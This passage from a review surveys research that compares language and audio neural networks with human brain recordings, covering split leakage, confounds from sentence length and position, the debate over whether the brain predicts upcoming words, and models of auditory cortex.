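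Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI from 112 native speakers of English, Mandarin or French who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. Language models predicted activity in much the same brain regions in all three languages, but these regions hardly changed from layer to layer, so there was little sign of a hierarchy matching layers to regions. Contextual embeddings did not consistently outperform static word embeddings, which represent a word the same way wherever it appears. Neither surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is under the model, nor the dimensionality of each layer varied across layers in the same way as the accuracy of the brain predictions.

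Yang and colleagues suggest that the models predict the brain mainly through information about word meaning that every layer preserves. Their results are evidence against a hierarchy laid out across the cortex, but they provide little evidence about the timing that Goldstein and colleagues measured, because a scan every two seconds cannot show an order that unfolds within a few hundred milliseconds. Yang and colleagues also averaged activity within 416 regions, which could hide finer differences, and mainly used versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of model.

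### How shuffled splits leak information

A more basic problem with the influential 2021 results is that Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training set and the test set.

Suppose a voxel responds to the four sentences of one passage with 8, 9, 9 and 8, to those of a second with 2, 3, 3 and 2, and to those of a third with 5, 6, 6 and 5. The levels may differ because of the topics or because the scanner signal drifted. Suppose also that a "model" receives only the identity of the passage a sentence comes from, and predicts the average training response for that passage. If the researcher holds out the second sentence of each passage, the model predicts 8.3, 2.3 and 5.3. The true responses are 9, 3 and 6, so the correlation is 1. If the researcher holds out the whole first passage, the training data contain no responses to it.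 The model then predicts 4, the average of the other two passages, for all four sentences, and captures none of the variation among them.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) used a control model with no linguistic content that works in much the same way. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more models and more ways of extracting their embeddings. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not significantly outperform the control on any of the three datasets. The control accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the Pereira data, more than half in the Fedorenko data and nearly all in the Blank data.

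In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) had already found that the score on the Pereira data fell from about 0.35 to 0.10 when they held out whole passages instead of single sentences. They noted that part of the drop might come from the difficulty of predicting responses to unfamiliar topics. Hadidi and colleagues reduced this difficulty by always including other passages on the test topics in the training set. They acknowledge that the control probably captures some real responses to language, since sentences in one passage share a subject. With a shuffled split, researchers cannot separate those responses from slow changes in the signal.

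With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, the main conclusions about which models are most like the brain failed to replicate:

- **Next-word prediction.** Among models that use context, the ability to predict words no longer had a significant correlation with brain scores in any dataset. A correlation appeared only when the analysis included two static word-embedding models, which were poor at both.
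- **Agreement between datasets.** Apart from the static models, those that did well on one dataset did not reliably do well on another. Only one of nine correlations was significant.
- **The advantage of GPT-style models.** These models read from left to right, whereas models like BERT also use the words that follow. In the Pereira data, GPT-style models were significantly better in 51% of comparisons when the researchers represented a sentence by its last token, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or added up all its tokens.

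This criticism applies to a small part of the field. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in eight studies, including several well-known ones on these datasets, but in only one of the 28 they reviewed on other recordings. Caucheteux and King kept their test data separate, so the criticism does not affect the link they found between word prediction and brain scores. According to Hadidi and colleagues, results from other datasets are mixed but lean towards such a link, especially with longer stories and larger samples. Such a link does not settle whether the brain itself predicts upcoming words.

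### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Better splits do not remove features of the text that both the brain and the model track for uninteresting reasons. The success of untrained transformers turned out to depend on two of them. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how GPT2-XL picks them up with random weights:

1. The nonlinearity in the first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Adding up the outputs for all the tokens in a sentence therefore gives a larger total for a longer sentence, so the embedding contains the sentence's length.
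2. The model adds a fixed set of numbers to each token according to its position in the text. Even if these numbers are random, sentences at the same position in different passages get similar embeddings.

In the Pereira data, sentence length and position together accounted for at least 98% of the variance that the untrained model explained, and the model explained no significant additional variance in any voxel. Hadidi and colleagues found the same result in the other two datasets using word position and word rate, the number of words heard per scan. These findings remove the main evidence in these datasets that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like.

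To find out how much of a trained model's success has a simple explanation, both teams compared three regressions: one on the simple features, one on the language model and one on both together. The share of the model's success that the simple features account for is

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

where R² is the fraction of variance explained in held-out data. For example, if the language model alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features 3% and both together 4%, the language model adds one percentage point. That is a quarter of its own score, so the simple features account for 75% of it.

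Feghhi and colleagues added features one group at a time in the two experiments that make up the Pereira data:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Plus separate embeddings for each sense of a word | 86% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The table divides up only the variance that GPT2-XL explained, which in these experiments was 3 to 4% of the total before any correction for noise. The last row is harder to interpret than the others because the team made the structure embeddings by averaging GPT2-XL's own responses to 100 sentences with the same grammar but different words.

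In the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In the Blank data, word rate and a signal that rises at the start of each story accounted for nearly all of the variance that GPT2-XL explained, though the model explained hardly any. Three other language models gave similar results.

Some of these features may still reflect language processing. In the Fedorenko recordings, the activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence. Word position predicts this rise, but so would a correct theory of how people combine words. Hadidi and colleagues therefore leave open what position-related brain responses represent. They conclude that the Pereira data are unsuitable for deciding which linguistic features drive the match between models and brains. This conclusion also weakens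 Kauf and colleagues' finding that word meaning matters more than grammar.

### What survives

Trained language models still predict responses to new passages and sentences when researchers split the data properly. Models that use context also score higher than static word embeddings on all three datasets. This may be partly because they encode position, which static embeddings do not. Position and word rate alone matched the contextual models on the Fedorenko data and beat them on the Blank data. When the regression already included the simple features, adding GPT2-XL significantly improved predictions in about 3% of voxels in the Pereira data, 5% of electrodes in the Fedorenko data and none of the regions in the Blank data.

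These percentages probably underestimate what language models can add. A layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, while the larger Pereira experiment has 384 sentences, so the regression overfits easily and small sets of features have an advantage. Caucheteux and King, who studied many more people, found that contextual embeddings raised the correlation by 0.010 to 0.016 over word embeddings in several temporal, parietal and frontal areas. The best scores are around 0.05, so these gains are sizeable.

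Combining recordings from different people also improves prediction. *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment* (2025) combined ECoG from eight people who heard the same podcast into response patterns common to all of them. Language models predicted these shared patterns substantially better than they predicted activity at individual electrodes. This suggests that much of what the models capture is the listeners' shared response to the story.

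### A stricter test that no model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction scores alone cannot establish that a model processes language as the brain does. Jia's framework, L-PACT, has four tests:

- **Prediction.** The model's embeddings must predict held-out brain activity better than simple features do, and better than the best of a set of controls, such as random numbers with the same number of dimensions or the real embeddings shifted in time.
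- **Relations.** The model's pattern of similarity to different recording sites must resemble the pattern of similarity among the sites themselves.
- **Removal.** Taking one kind of information out of the embeddings, such as where clauses end, must harm predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of others.
- **Reliability.** The model's score must come close enough to the agreement between repeated brain recordings.

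A comparison passes overall only if it passes all four tests, survives the controls and replicates across recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed even one of the four tests.

Jia included positive controls to check that the procedure could detect a match. The procedure detected brain responses to the start of words and to the loudness of speech. One brain recording, used in place of the model, passed the tests of relations and reliability in one dataset but not in another. A signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed all four tests. However, Jia did not show that any real brain response passes the prediction test on the same terms as the language models, so the controls do not establish that the whole procedure would detect a model that does resemble the brain.

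The data were also limited, as one MEG dataset supplied 134 of the 146 comparisons, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Requiring models to pass every test is demanding, since a model with an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions would meet them all only 26% of the time. But the models failed each test separately, so this requirement did not decide the outcome. More importantly, only 35 of 414 prediction scores were above zero even before comparison with the controls. Other teams regularly obtain positive scores from the same kinds of recordings, so Jia's analysis may have been too insensitive to detect what the models share with the brain. The results are good evidence that these particular comparisons do not support a strong claim, but they are only weak evidence that no language model could support one.

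### Proteins and damaged models

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested whether the scores come only from the architecture or from having many units, using three transformers trained on protein sequences. These models had learned to fill in missing amino acids, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. On fMRI recordings of six people reading 243 sentences from the Pereira data, none scored above 0.03 after correction for the noise ceiling. The worst comparable model trained on text scored 0.23.

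Parra's result shows that training on human language matters, but it does not show that the brain and the models process sentences alike, because static word embeddings, which ignore context, are also learned from human language. The study had no baseline for sentence length or position. When Parra removed the information about word position from the text models, their scores fell by as much as 0.4. Parra attributes the drop to the loss of sentence structure, but the scores would also drop if they depended heavily on position. The paper does not report whether the test sets kept passages whole.

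Cui, Sun and colleagues (*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, 2026) disabled parts of language models to find out which parts matter for the models' match with brain activity. They used six multilingual models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters and the same *Little Prince* recordings as Yang and colleagues. While training each model further on English, Chinese and French, they estimated how much each parameter contributed to the model's performance in each language. They then set to zero either the top 1% of the parameters that mattered in all three languages or the top 1% of those that mattered especially in one.

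Damage to the shared parameters lowered the average encoding score across the brain by 60%. It also made the models far worse at predicting text. In one model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model in that state has lost most of its language ability, so it would predict brain responses badly whichever of its abilities the brain shares. Cui and colleagues removed randomly chosen parameters as a control, but they accept that this does not rule out this explanation. They propose comparing different lesions that harm the model's language ability equally.

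The language-specific lesions are more informative because the models still worked. Damaging the parameters for English, French or Chinese worsened predictions most for speakers of that language. The English and French lesions also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, as one might expect from two related languages. Cui and colleagues infer that the brain, too, has a shared system for language with smaller specialisations for particular languages. The experiment does not require that conclusion, because a lesion that makes a model worse at French will also make its embeddings of French text less informative, and they will then predict French listeners less well however the brain is organised.

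As in Merlin and Toneva's experiments with brain-misaligned models, the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information a model needs to handle language. This overlap makes it unlikely that sentence length and position explain everything, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses the information in the same way as the model does.

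## Whether the brain predicts upcoming words as language models do

Engineers train models such as GPT-2 to predict the next word. If the brain does the same while a person listens, that could explain why these models predict brain activity, and brains and models would share a computation. But the statement that the brain predicts words can mean three different things:

- **Easier processing.** People process a word more easily when the context makes it likely.
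- **Pre-activation.** The brain activates features of a specific word, such as its meaning, before the person hears it.
- **Learning by prediction.** The brain learns language by guessing upcoming words and correcting its errors, as a language model does in training.

Easier processing is well established. Researchers disagree about pre-activation, and there is hardly any direct evidence for learning by prediction.

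### Surprisal and the N400

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words)

The probability p usually comes from a language model. In one podcast, a photographer throws down some cookies to try to entice the monkeys. GPT-2 gave the word "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, so its surprisal was 0.29 bits. If GPT-2 had given "squirrels" a probability of 0.01, the surprisal of that word would have been 6.6 bits.

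The review *Prediction in reading* reports that readers look longer at words with higher surprisal and that these words produce a larger N400. The N400 is a negative voltage in EEG recordings that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* notes that predictable words also produce an N400, so it is not purely an error signal.

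These effects occur after the word has begun, so they don't show that the brain activated the word in advance. A likely word may be easier to fit into the sentence once it arrives. Bernstein Network's *Language processing* (2026) describes a study in which more likely words evoked weaker responses and brain activity also rose before words began. But that rise could reflect readiness for any word, so it doesn't show that the brain represented a particular one.

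Human expectations also differ from those of language models. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models get better at predicting words, the probabilities they assign at first fit human reading times more closely. It argues that the strongest models now predict words too well to be good models of people, partly because their memory far exceeds ours.

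Grammar seems to limit human predictions as well. In three MEG experiments, *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* found a stronger response to surprisal within a phrase or similar unit than across its boundary. ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt, describes similar findings and concludes that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. The experiments measured responses to surprisal, so they provide evidence about how the brain uses context but don't settle whether it activates specific words in advance.

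### Brain activity before a word begins

The most influential evidence for pre-activation comes from Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. They first asked people to guess each of the roughly 5,000 words in the 30-minute podcast, with 50 people guessing each word. On average, 28% guessed correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave that word. People can predict many words when asked to, but this does not show that they do so while listening normally.

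To test that, the team recorded ECoG from nine epilepsy patients who only listened to the podcast. As in the later study of GPT-2's layers, they fitted a separate encoding model for each moment around the start of a word. They used static embeddings because GPT-2's contextual embeddings also contain information about earlier words, which the patients had already heard. The static embeddings predicted activity above chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, a result researchers call pre-onset encoding.

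Neighbouring words are related, so the embedding of an upcoming word might predict the response to the previous one. Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the previous word's information from each embedding, replacing the embeddings with random vectors that identified only the word, and excluding pairs of words that occurred more than once, and the effect remained each time.

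They also examined words that GPT-2 had predicted wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 predicted "ocean" but the speaker said "rainforest". Brain activity matched the wrong prediction before such words, and the word the patients heard afterwards. This suggests that the brain predicts upcoming words, but there may be another explanation. GPT-2 computes its prediction from the preceding words, so the prediction may match brain activity because it summarises what the listener has already heard.

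### Predictions several words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for signs that the brain predicts over longer distances. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people who listened to stories for about 26 minutes on average. To an encoding model based on GPT-2's embedding of the current word, they added a "forecast window" containing the embeddings of seven upcoming words. They then moved the window further ahead and measured how much it improved the prediction of brain activity.

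The improvement was greatest when the window ended eight words ahead, or about 3.15 seconds. The average encoding score rose by 23%. The best distance was longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, which Caucheteux and colleagues took as evidence that higher areas of the brain predict further ahead. But the difference between one frontal and one temporal area was only 0.9 words, or about a third of a second, while each scan took about 1.5 seconds.

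The true upcoming words improved the score more than words that GPT-2 generated as a continuation. Listeners can't know the true words in advance, so either they guess better than GPT-2, or part of the improvement comes from relations between words in the stories and does not require the brain to predict.

### The same pattern in the sound itself

Suppose a feature of the current word has a correlation of 0.4 with the same feature of the next word and 0.5 with the brain's response to the current word. Even if the brain responds only to words it has already heard, the next word's feature will have a correlation of about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with the response to the current word. An encoding model would then show pre-onset encoding although the brain does not predict upcoming words.

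Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether real speech produces this effect. They proceeded as follows:

1. They reproduced the original findings in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Embeddings predicted brain activity before words began, and did so better for predictable words.
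2. They replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the stories, described by its loudness overall and in eight frequency bands. The upcoming word's embedding predicted the earlier sound, again better when the word was predictable. A sound recording cannot predict anything, so relations between words must have produced the pattern.
3. They applied the earlier controls to the sound. It remained predictable after they excluded repeated word pairs, and also after they removed the previous word's information from each embedding.
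4. They repeated the tests on the podcast from the 2022 study and found the same problem.

Removing the previous word's information from the upcoming word's embedding fails as a control because the embedding still identifies the upcoming word, and the sound or brain activity still contains the earlier words. The regression can therefore relearn which words tend to follow which.

A second MEG dataset, from 27 people, further supports this explanation. Its stories used computer-generated speech, and the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain recordings and the sound.

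In the published reviews of the paper by Schönmann and colleagues, one reviewer asked whether prediction simply means learning such relations between words. The team replied that a system can contain these relations passively, as a sound recording does, without using them to generate an expectation. Another reviewer noted that some real pre-activation might remain. The team accepted this and proposed counting pre-onset encoding as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a passive system such as the sound.

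Their MEG data did not meet this standard. But MEG is much noisier than a sound file, and noise lowers the brain's score, so failing to exceed the baseline is only weak evidence that the brain does not predict. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the original method cannot show whether the brain predicts.

### Comparing activity before and after the word

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the same ten-hour MEG recordings and the ECoG recordings from the podcast. They removed the influence of the eight preceding words, about two seconds of speech, from each word's embedding, and encoding before word onset hardly changed. They also separated their training and test data in time, whereas the 2022 study had split words at random, so leakage between the two sets is unlikely to explain the pre-onset encoding.

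They then used temporal generalization, fitting an encoding model to brain activity at one moment and testing it at another. If the brain activates the same pattern before a word as after it, a model fitted about 300 milliseconds after the word begins should also work before it begins. It did so only in a window of at most about 400 milliseconds. This generalization disappeared when the team removed the correlation between activity before and after the word, although encoding before word onset largely remained.

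In another test, they added the embeddings of future words to the encoding model, much as Caucheteux and colleagues had done with fMRI. The next word's embedding improved predictions only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. A new word began every 230 to 240 milliseconds on average, so the listener was already hearing the next word by then. The embeddings of earlier words continued to improve predictions after the current word had begun.

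Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI study got a different result because fMRI is slow. The study averaged the embeddings of all the words heard during each scan, so the averages may have captured the general meaning of a passage more than specific words. If so, the brain might anticipate that general meaning, but the result would not show that it predicts particular words eight positions ahead.

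The result for future words also conflicts with one of the original controls. Goldstein and colleagues found that adding the upcoming word to the previous one improved predictions before the upcoming word began. The random split in that study may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Where the two critiques disagree

Azizpour and colleagues concluded from the decorrelated embeddings that similarity between neighbouring words cannot explain pre-onset encoding. They interpret this encoding as a real neural signal in a different code from the one the brain uses after hearing a word. Schönmann and colleagues show that this conclusion does not follow, because the effect also survives decorrelation in a sound recording. In their response to the reviews of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour and colleagues accept that remaining relations between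 words might explain the effect.

One reviewer also objected that the brain could represent a predicted word more abstractly than a heard one, in which case temporal generalization would fail even if the brain predicts. The authors agreed that this test rules out only an early copy of the later pattern, but replied that adding future words should have helped if the brain represented them in any form that a linear regression can detect.

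Another reason the failure to generalise is weak evidence is that a model fitted at one moment can fail at another even when the brain represents the same word at both. This can happen because the pattern of activity representing a feature of speech keeps changing after a person hears it, as Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025) found in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*.

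The finding that past words persist has a simpler explanation too. Another reviewer pointed out that listeners often recognise a word only near its end, so the brain is still processing it when the next one begins. Azizpour and colleagues answered that the word two before the current one also improved predictions, and late recognition may not explain an effect that lasts that long.

### The feature-discovery alternative

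The main evidence that the brain learns by prediction is that models which predict words better often predict brain activity better. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation. To predict the next word, a model needs information about grammar, topic and meaning. The brain needs much of the same information to understand speech, whether or not it learned by prediction.

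They tested 97 representations from language models, translation models and simpler tools on fMRI recordings of five people listening to stories. For each representation, they compared its encoding score with three other abilities:

| Ability of the representation | Correlation with encoding score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other representations in general | 0.86 |
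| Predicting features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

Antonello and Huth conclude that all three correlations probably arise because some representations contain more generally useful information about language. If the first correlation showed that the brain's goal is to predict words, the last would suggest that its goal is to translate English into German, which none of the five people spoke fluently.

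They also compared layers within GPT-2. The ninth of its 12 layers predicted brain activity better than the last, even though the last was the best at predicting the next word. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no significant extra variance. If some brain area represented next-word predictions as GPT-2 does, adding the last layer should have improved predictions of that area's activity.

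This is good evidence against a close match between GPT-2's output and what fMRI can measure. It does not rule out faster predictions or predictions of general meaning. Antonello and Huth say their results are not evidence against predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. They want those who favour prediction of meaning to state the idea precisely enough to test. Goldstein and colleagues leave the question of whether people learn language from prediction errors to future studies.

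### Recent evidence and a better experiment

Two newer findings support pre-activation, but both have the same problem. In one, *The Road Not Taken* used ECoG recordings of natural conversation and found that the average embedding of several likely next words predicted brain activity before a word better than any single candidate did. A language model chose those candidates based on the preceding words, so their average may mostly reflect the context.

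In *Are predictable words processed earlier?*, Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ten-hour MEG recordings with embeddings that excluded the current word. These embeddings predicted brain activity in two periods, one near the start of the word and one about 500 milliseconds later. In the earlier period, deeper layers matched later activity, and this order was clearer for predictable words. They think this may reflect pre-activation, but embeddings of earlier words could also match the brain's continuing response to those words.

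*Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on the Schönmann study, calls for causal experiments to supplement encoding models. A useful starting point is an older controlled experiment, *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, which used 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences. Both sentences in a pair made the same final word, such as "baby", highly predictable, but in almost every pair they had no other content words in common. Distinct patterns of MEG activity appeared about 100 milliseconds after the final word became predictable.

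That is better evidence for pre-activation than pre-onset encoding in a podcast, because shared words can't easily explain it. Shared topics still might, since sentences that lead to "baby" are likely to be about families. A stronger experiment would also control for topic. For example, two sentences about the same family might lead to "baby" and "doctor", while a sentence in a different setting also leads to "baby". The experiment would use speech at a natural pace, because long pauses may encourage people to guess deliberately.

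If the brain activates specific words before the listener hears them, its activity just before the final word should be more similar for the two sentences where listeners expect "baby" than for the two that share a topic but have different expected words. If the brain only processes what the listener has already heard, the expected word should make no difference. Researchers should run the same comparison on the sound and on embeddings of the preceding words to reveal any similarity that comes from the sentences themselves.

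This experiment would not show how people learn language. For that, researchers would need to manipulate prediction errors while people learn new words or grammar, and test whether learning changes as the theory predicts.

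## Hearing: networks and the auditory cortex

Language models receive text already divided into words, whereas the auditory system starts from vibrations in the air and processes them extensively before any signal reaches the cortex.

### From the ear to the cortex

The cochlea, a spiral organ in the inner ear, separates sound by frequency. Models represent its output as a cochleagram, which shows how much energy each frequency has at each moment. The auditory nerve carries the cochlea's signals to the brainstem and midbrain, which pass them on to primary auditory cortex. Some of the non-primary areas surrounding it respond selectively to speech or music. In other animals, anatomists divide auditory cortex into three successive stages, but it is unclear whether human auditory cortex is organised the same way.

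Drakopoulos, Pellatt and colleagues (2025) write in *Modelling neural coding in the auditory midbrain with high resolution and accuracy* that models of the cochlea are highly accurate, while models of the auditory brain lag far behind. The standard model of auditory cortex applies a bank of spectrotemporal filters to the cochleagram. Each filter detects energy that varies at a particular rate over time and with a particular spacing across frequencies. One filter might respond to the rhythm of syllables and another to the evenly spaced harmonics of a sung note. An encoding model then predicts each voxel's response from the filters' outputs.

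Neuroscientists designed these filters to imitate the known tuning of auditory neurons, which makes them a harder baseline to beat than an untrained network. But the model has only one stage of linear filters after the cochlea, which is not enough to recognise a word regardless of the speaker or the background noise.

### A network trained on words and music

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*, applied goal-driven modelling to hearing. They trained a network on two-second clips of speech and music mixed with background noise. It had to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a speech clip and which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. The researchers tried nearly 200 architectures and chose one with 12 layers. Sharing the first seven layers between the two tasks hardly affected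 performance, but sharing nearly all of them made it worse. The final network therefore splits into a speech branch and a music branch, which may parallel the separate speech and music areas in non-primary cortex.

The network recognised words about as well as people did, and both had difficulty with the same kinds and levels of noise (r² = 0.92). A simple measure of how much the noise distorted the cochleagram predicted human performance much less well (r² = 0.37). The network's confusions between musical genres resembled people's only loosely (r² = 0.25). Kell and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity on words may come from limits of the task itself, in which case any system as good as people would find the same conditions difficult. *From sound to source*, a later paper, tested models on recognising environmental sounds and found that none fully accounted for human behaviour.

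To compare the network with the brain, Kell and colleagues used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. They fitted encoding models on half the sounds and tested them on the other half. The network explained 69.9% of the explainable variance in the median voxel, compared with 55.1% for the spectrotemporal filters. An untrained copy of the network did worse than the filters.

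These percentages include a correction that many studies of vision omit. Noise in the recordings makes the test responses unreliable, but it also affects the weights that the regression learns, which makes the predictions unreliable too. The correction accounts for both:

corrected score = r² / (reliability of the recording × reliability of the prediction)

For example, if r² is 0.35, the recording's reliability is 0.70 and the prediction's is 0.80, the corrected score is 0.35/(0.70 × 0.80), or about 63%. Correcting only for noise in the recording would give 50%. A score of 70% in auditory cortex therefore doesn't mean that networks match hearing better than they match vision.

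Networks that performed their task better also tended to predict auditory cortex better. Across 57 architectures, each tested at 14 points in training, the correlation was 0.87 for word recognition and 0.85 for musical genre. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between barely trained and fully trained versions of the same networks, so it is weaker evidence that the pattern holds among networks that all perform well.

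The middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This order remained when Kell and colleagues excluded all speech and music, but it was absent in the untrained network. In vision, by contrast, the early layers usually match primary cortex best. Kell and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because sound passes through more processing stages before it reaches the cortex. They found no clear sign of the three cortical stages known from other animals.

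The network also led to a new finding about the brain. Its deeper layers responded less to steady, noise-like sounds than to sounds whose properties kept changing. The researchers then found the same difference in the fMRI recordings of non-primary cortex, but not in or around primary cortex. This is the kind of confirmed prediction a research programme needs to meet Lakatos's standard, although the recordings already existed.

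### Which audio models fail, and why

Because one successful network could be an exception, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared nine publicly available networks with ten that the researchers trained themselves. The researchers used the same 165 sounds and added recordings from another 20 people. All ten of their own networks predicted the recordings better than the spectrotemporal filters did, but only five of the public ones did. Shuffling a network's trained weights always made its predictions worse than the filters'.

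Most of the networks explained between 60% and 75% of the explainable variance. RSA ranked them in a similar order, but even the best scored far below the noise ceiling and not much above the filters. The gap between the two measures suggests that the networks contain many of the features that auditory cortex uses, but in different proportions or alongside features that the cortex lacks.

Three of the public networks were speech recognition systems, and all predicted brain responses less well than Tuckute and colleagues' main networks. Engineers often train such systems on clean recordings because separate software removes the noise. When the researchers retrained their own networks on speech without background noise, the match to the brain became worse for both architectures and both tasks tested, word and speaker recognition. Responses selective for music and pitch also became harder to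 predict. These results fit the contravariance principle, since noise makes the task harder and rules out some ways of solving it. They do not prove that clean training data caused the public systems' low scores, because those systems differed in many other ways.

The researchers could also isolate the effect of the task. Each training clip had labels for a spoken word, the speaker and the background sound, so networks could learn different tasks from identical sounds. Networks trained to recognise words or speakers generally best predicted speech-selective responses. Those trained to recognise background sounds, which included many instruments and styles of music, best predicted responses selective for music or pitch. A network trained on all three tasks did about as well as the best single-task network for each kind of response, and had the best overall score.

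This is stronger evidence that tasks shape representations than most comparisons of image networks provide, because the sounds were the same and only the labels changed. It doesn't show that the brain acquired its speech and music areas by learning these tasks. The researchers also leave open whether learning without labels could produce such tuning.

Researchers have since tried other ways to make audio networks more like the brain. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) reports that networks given a spatial layout like that of the cortex still predicted fMRI responses accurately. The layout hardly changed the encoding score, as with the spatially organised vision network that Thobani and colleagues tested.

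### Speech models that learn without labels

Self-supervised speech models learn from sound alone and, like children, do not rely on millions of labelled clips. One of them, wav2vec 2.0, hides parts of a recording and learns to pick the missing piece from a set of alternatives. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) trained it on 600 hours of speech, roughly what a young child might hear while learning a language. They compared it with fMRI recordings of 412 English, French and Mandarin speakers, who each listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language.

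The model predicted activity in nearly all of the cortex, and most accurately in auditory cortex. Learning without labels gave slightly better predictions than training on labelled speech sounds. Among the model's transformer layers, the first best predicted auditory cortex, while deeper ones best predicted areas further along the speech pathway, including the inferior frontal gyrus. To find out what kind of experience mattered, the researchers trained copies of the model on different sounds:

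| Training | Increase in average correlation over the row above |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| 600 hours of sounds other than speech | 0.006 |
| 600 hours of speech in a foreign language | 0.002 |
| 600 hours of speech in the listener's language | 0.002 |

The differences were statistically significant, but learning about sound in general produced most of the gain. In two temporal areas important for speech, the untrained model reached 67% of the score of the model trained on the listener's language, and the model trained on sounds other than speech reached 87%. The average score was 19% of the estimated noise ceiling across the brain and 74% in the area around primary auditory cortex.

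In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) found that the middle layers of four self-supervised models predicted responses in auditory cortex better than acoustic features or supervised models did. But in the comparison by Tuckute and colleagues, the self-supervised model wav2vec 2.0 was among the weaker models. The choice of sounds may explain the difference. Vaidya and colleagues studied responses to speech, whereas most of the 165 everyday sounds in the other comparison were not speech, and wav2vec 2.0 had been trained on recordings of people reading aloud.

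In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) compared HuBERT, another self-supervised speech model, with ECoG recordings from nine people who heard 599 English sentences. Their baseline was an encoding model based on acoustic and phonetic features. They could not record from the auditory nerve or midbrain in people, so they simulated responses there with established biophysical models.

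| Stage | Best HuBERT layer | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve (simulated) | Transformer layer 1 | 40% |
| Midbrain (simulated) | Transformer layer 1 | 76% |
| Primary auditory cortex | No clear preference | 3% (not significant) |
| Non-primary auditory cortex | Transformer layer 10 of 12 | 23% |

Li and colleagues conclude that HuBERT's layers follow the order of the auditory pathway, but the evidence has a gap at primary cortex, where no layer significantly outperformed the baseline. The results for the nerve and midbrain show that HuBERT resembles existing models of those stages, which is weaker evidence than a match with recorded neurons. Drakopoulos and colleagues' midbrain recordings from gerbils would allow a more direct test.

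Li and colleagues also tested whether the match between model and brain depends on language. HuBERT trained on English predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin, and the difference grew in deeper layers. The pattern reversed when a model trained on Mandarin predicted the responses of three Mandarin speakers. A simple acoustic model predicted responses to the two languages about equally well, so the recordings were not simply noisier for one language.

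This result, like that of Millet and colleagues, may not depend on the listener's knowledge. As in Cui and colleagues' lesion experiment, a model trained on English probably has better embeddings of English speech, whoever is listening. To separate the two explanations, researchers should play Mandarin to people who do and do not understand it, and test whether training the model on Mandarin improves predictions more for those who do.

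### Removing low-level speech features

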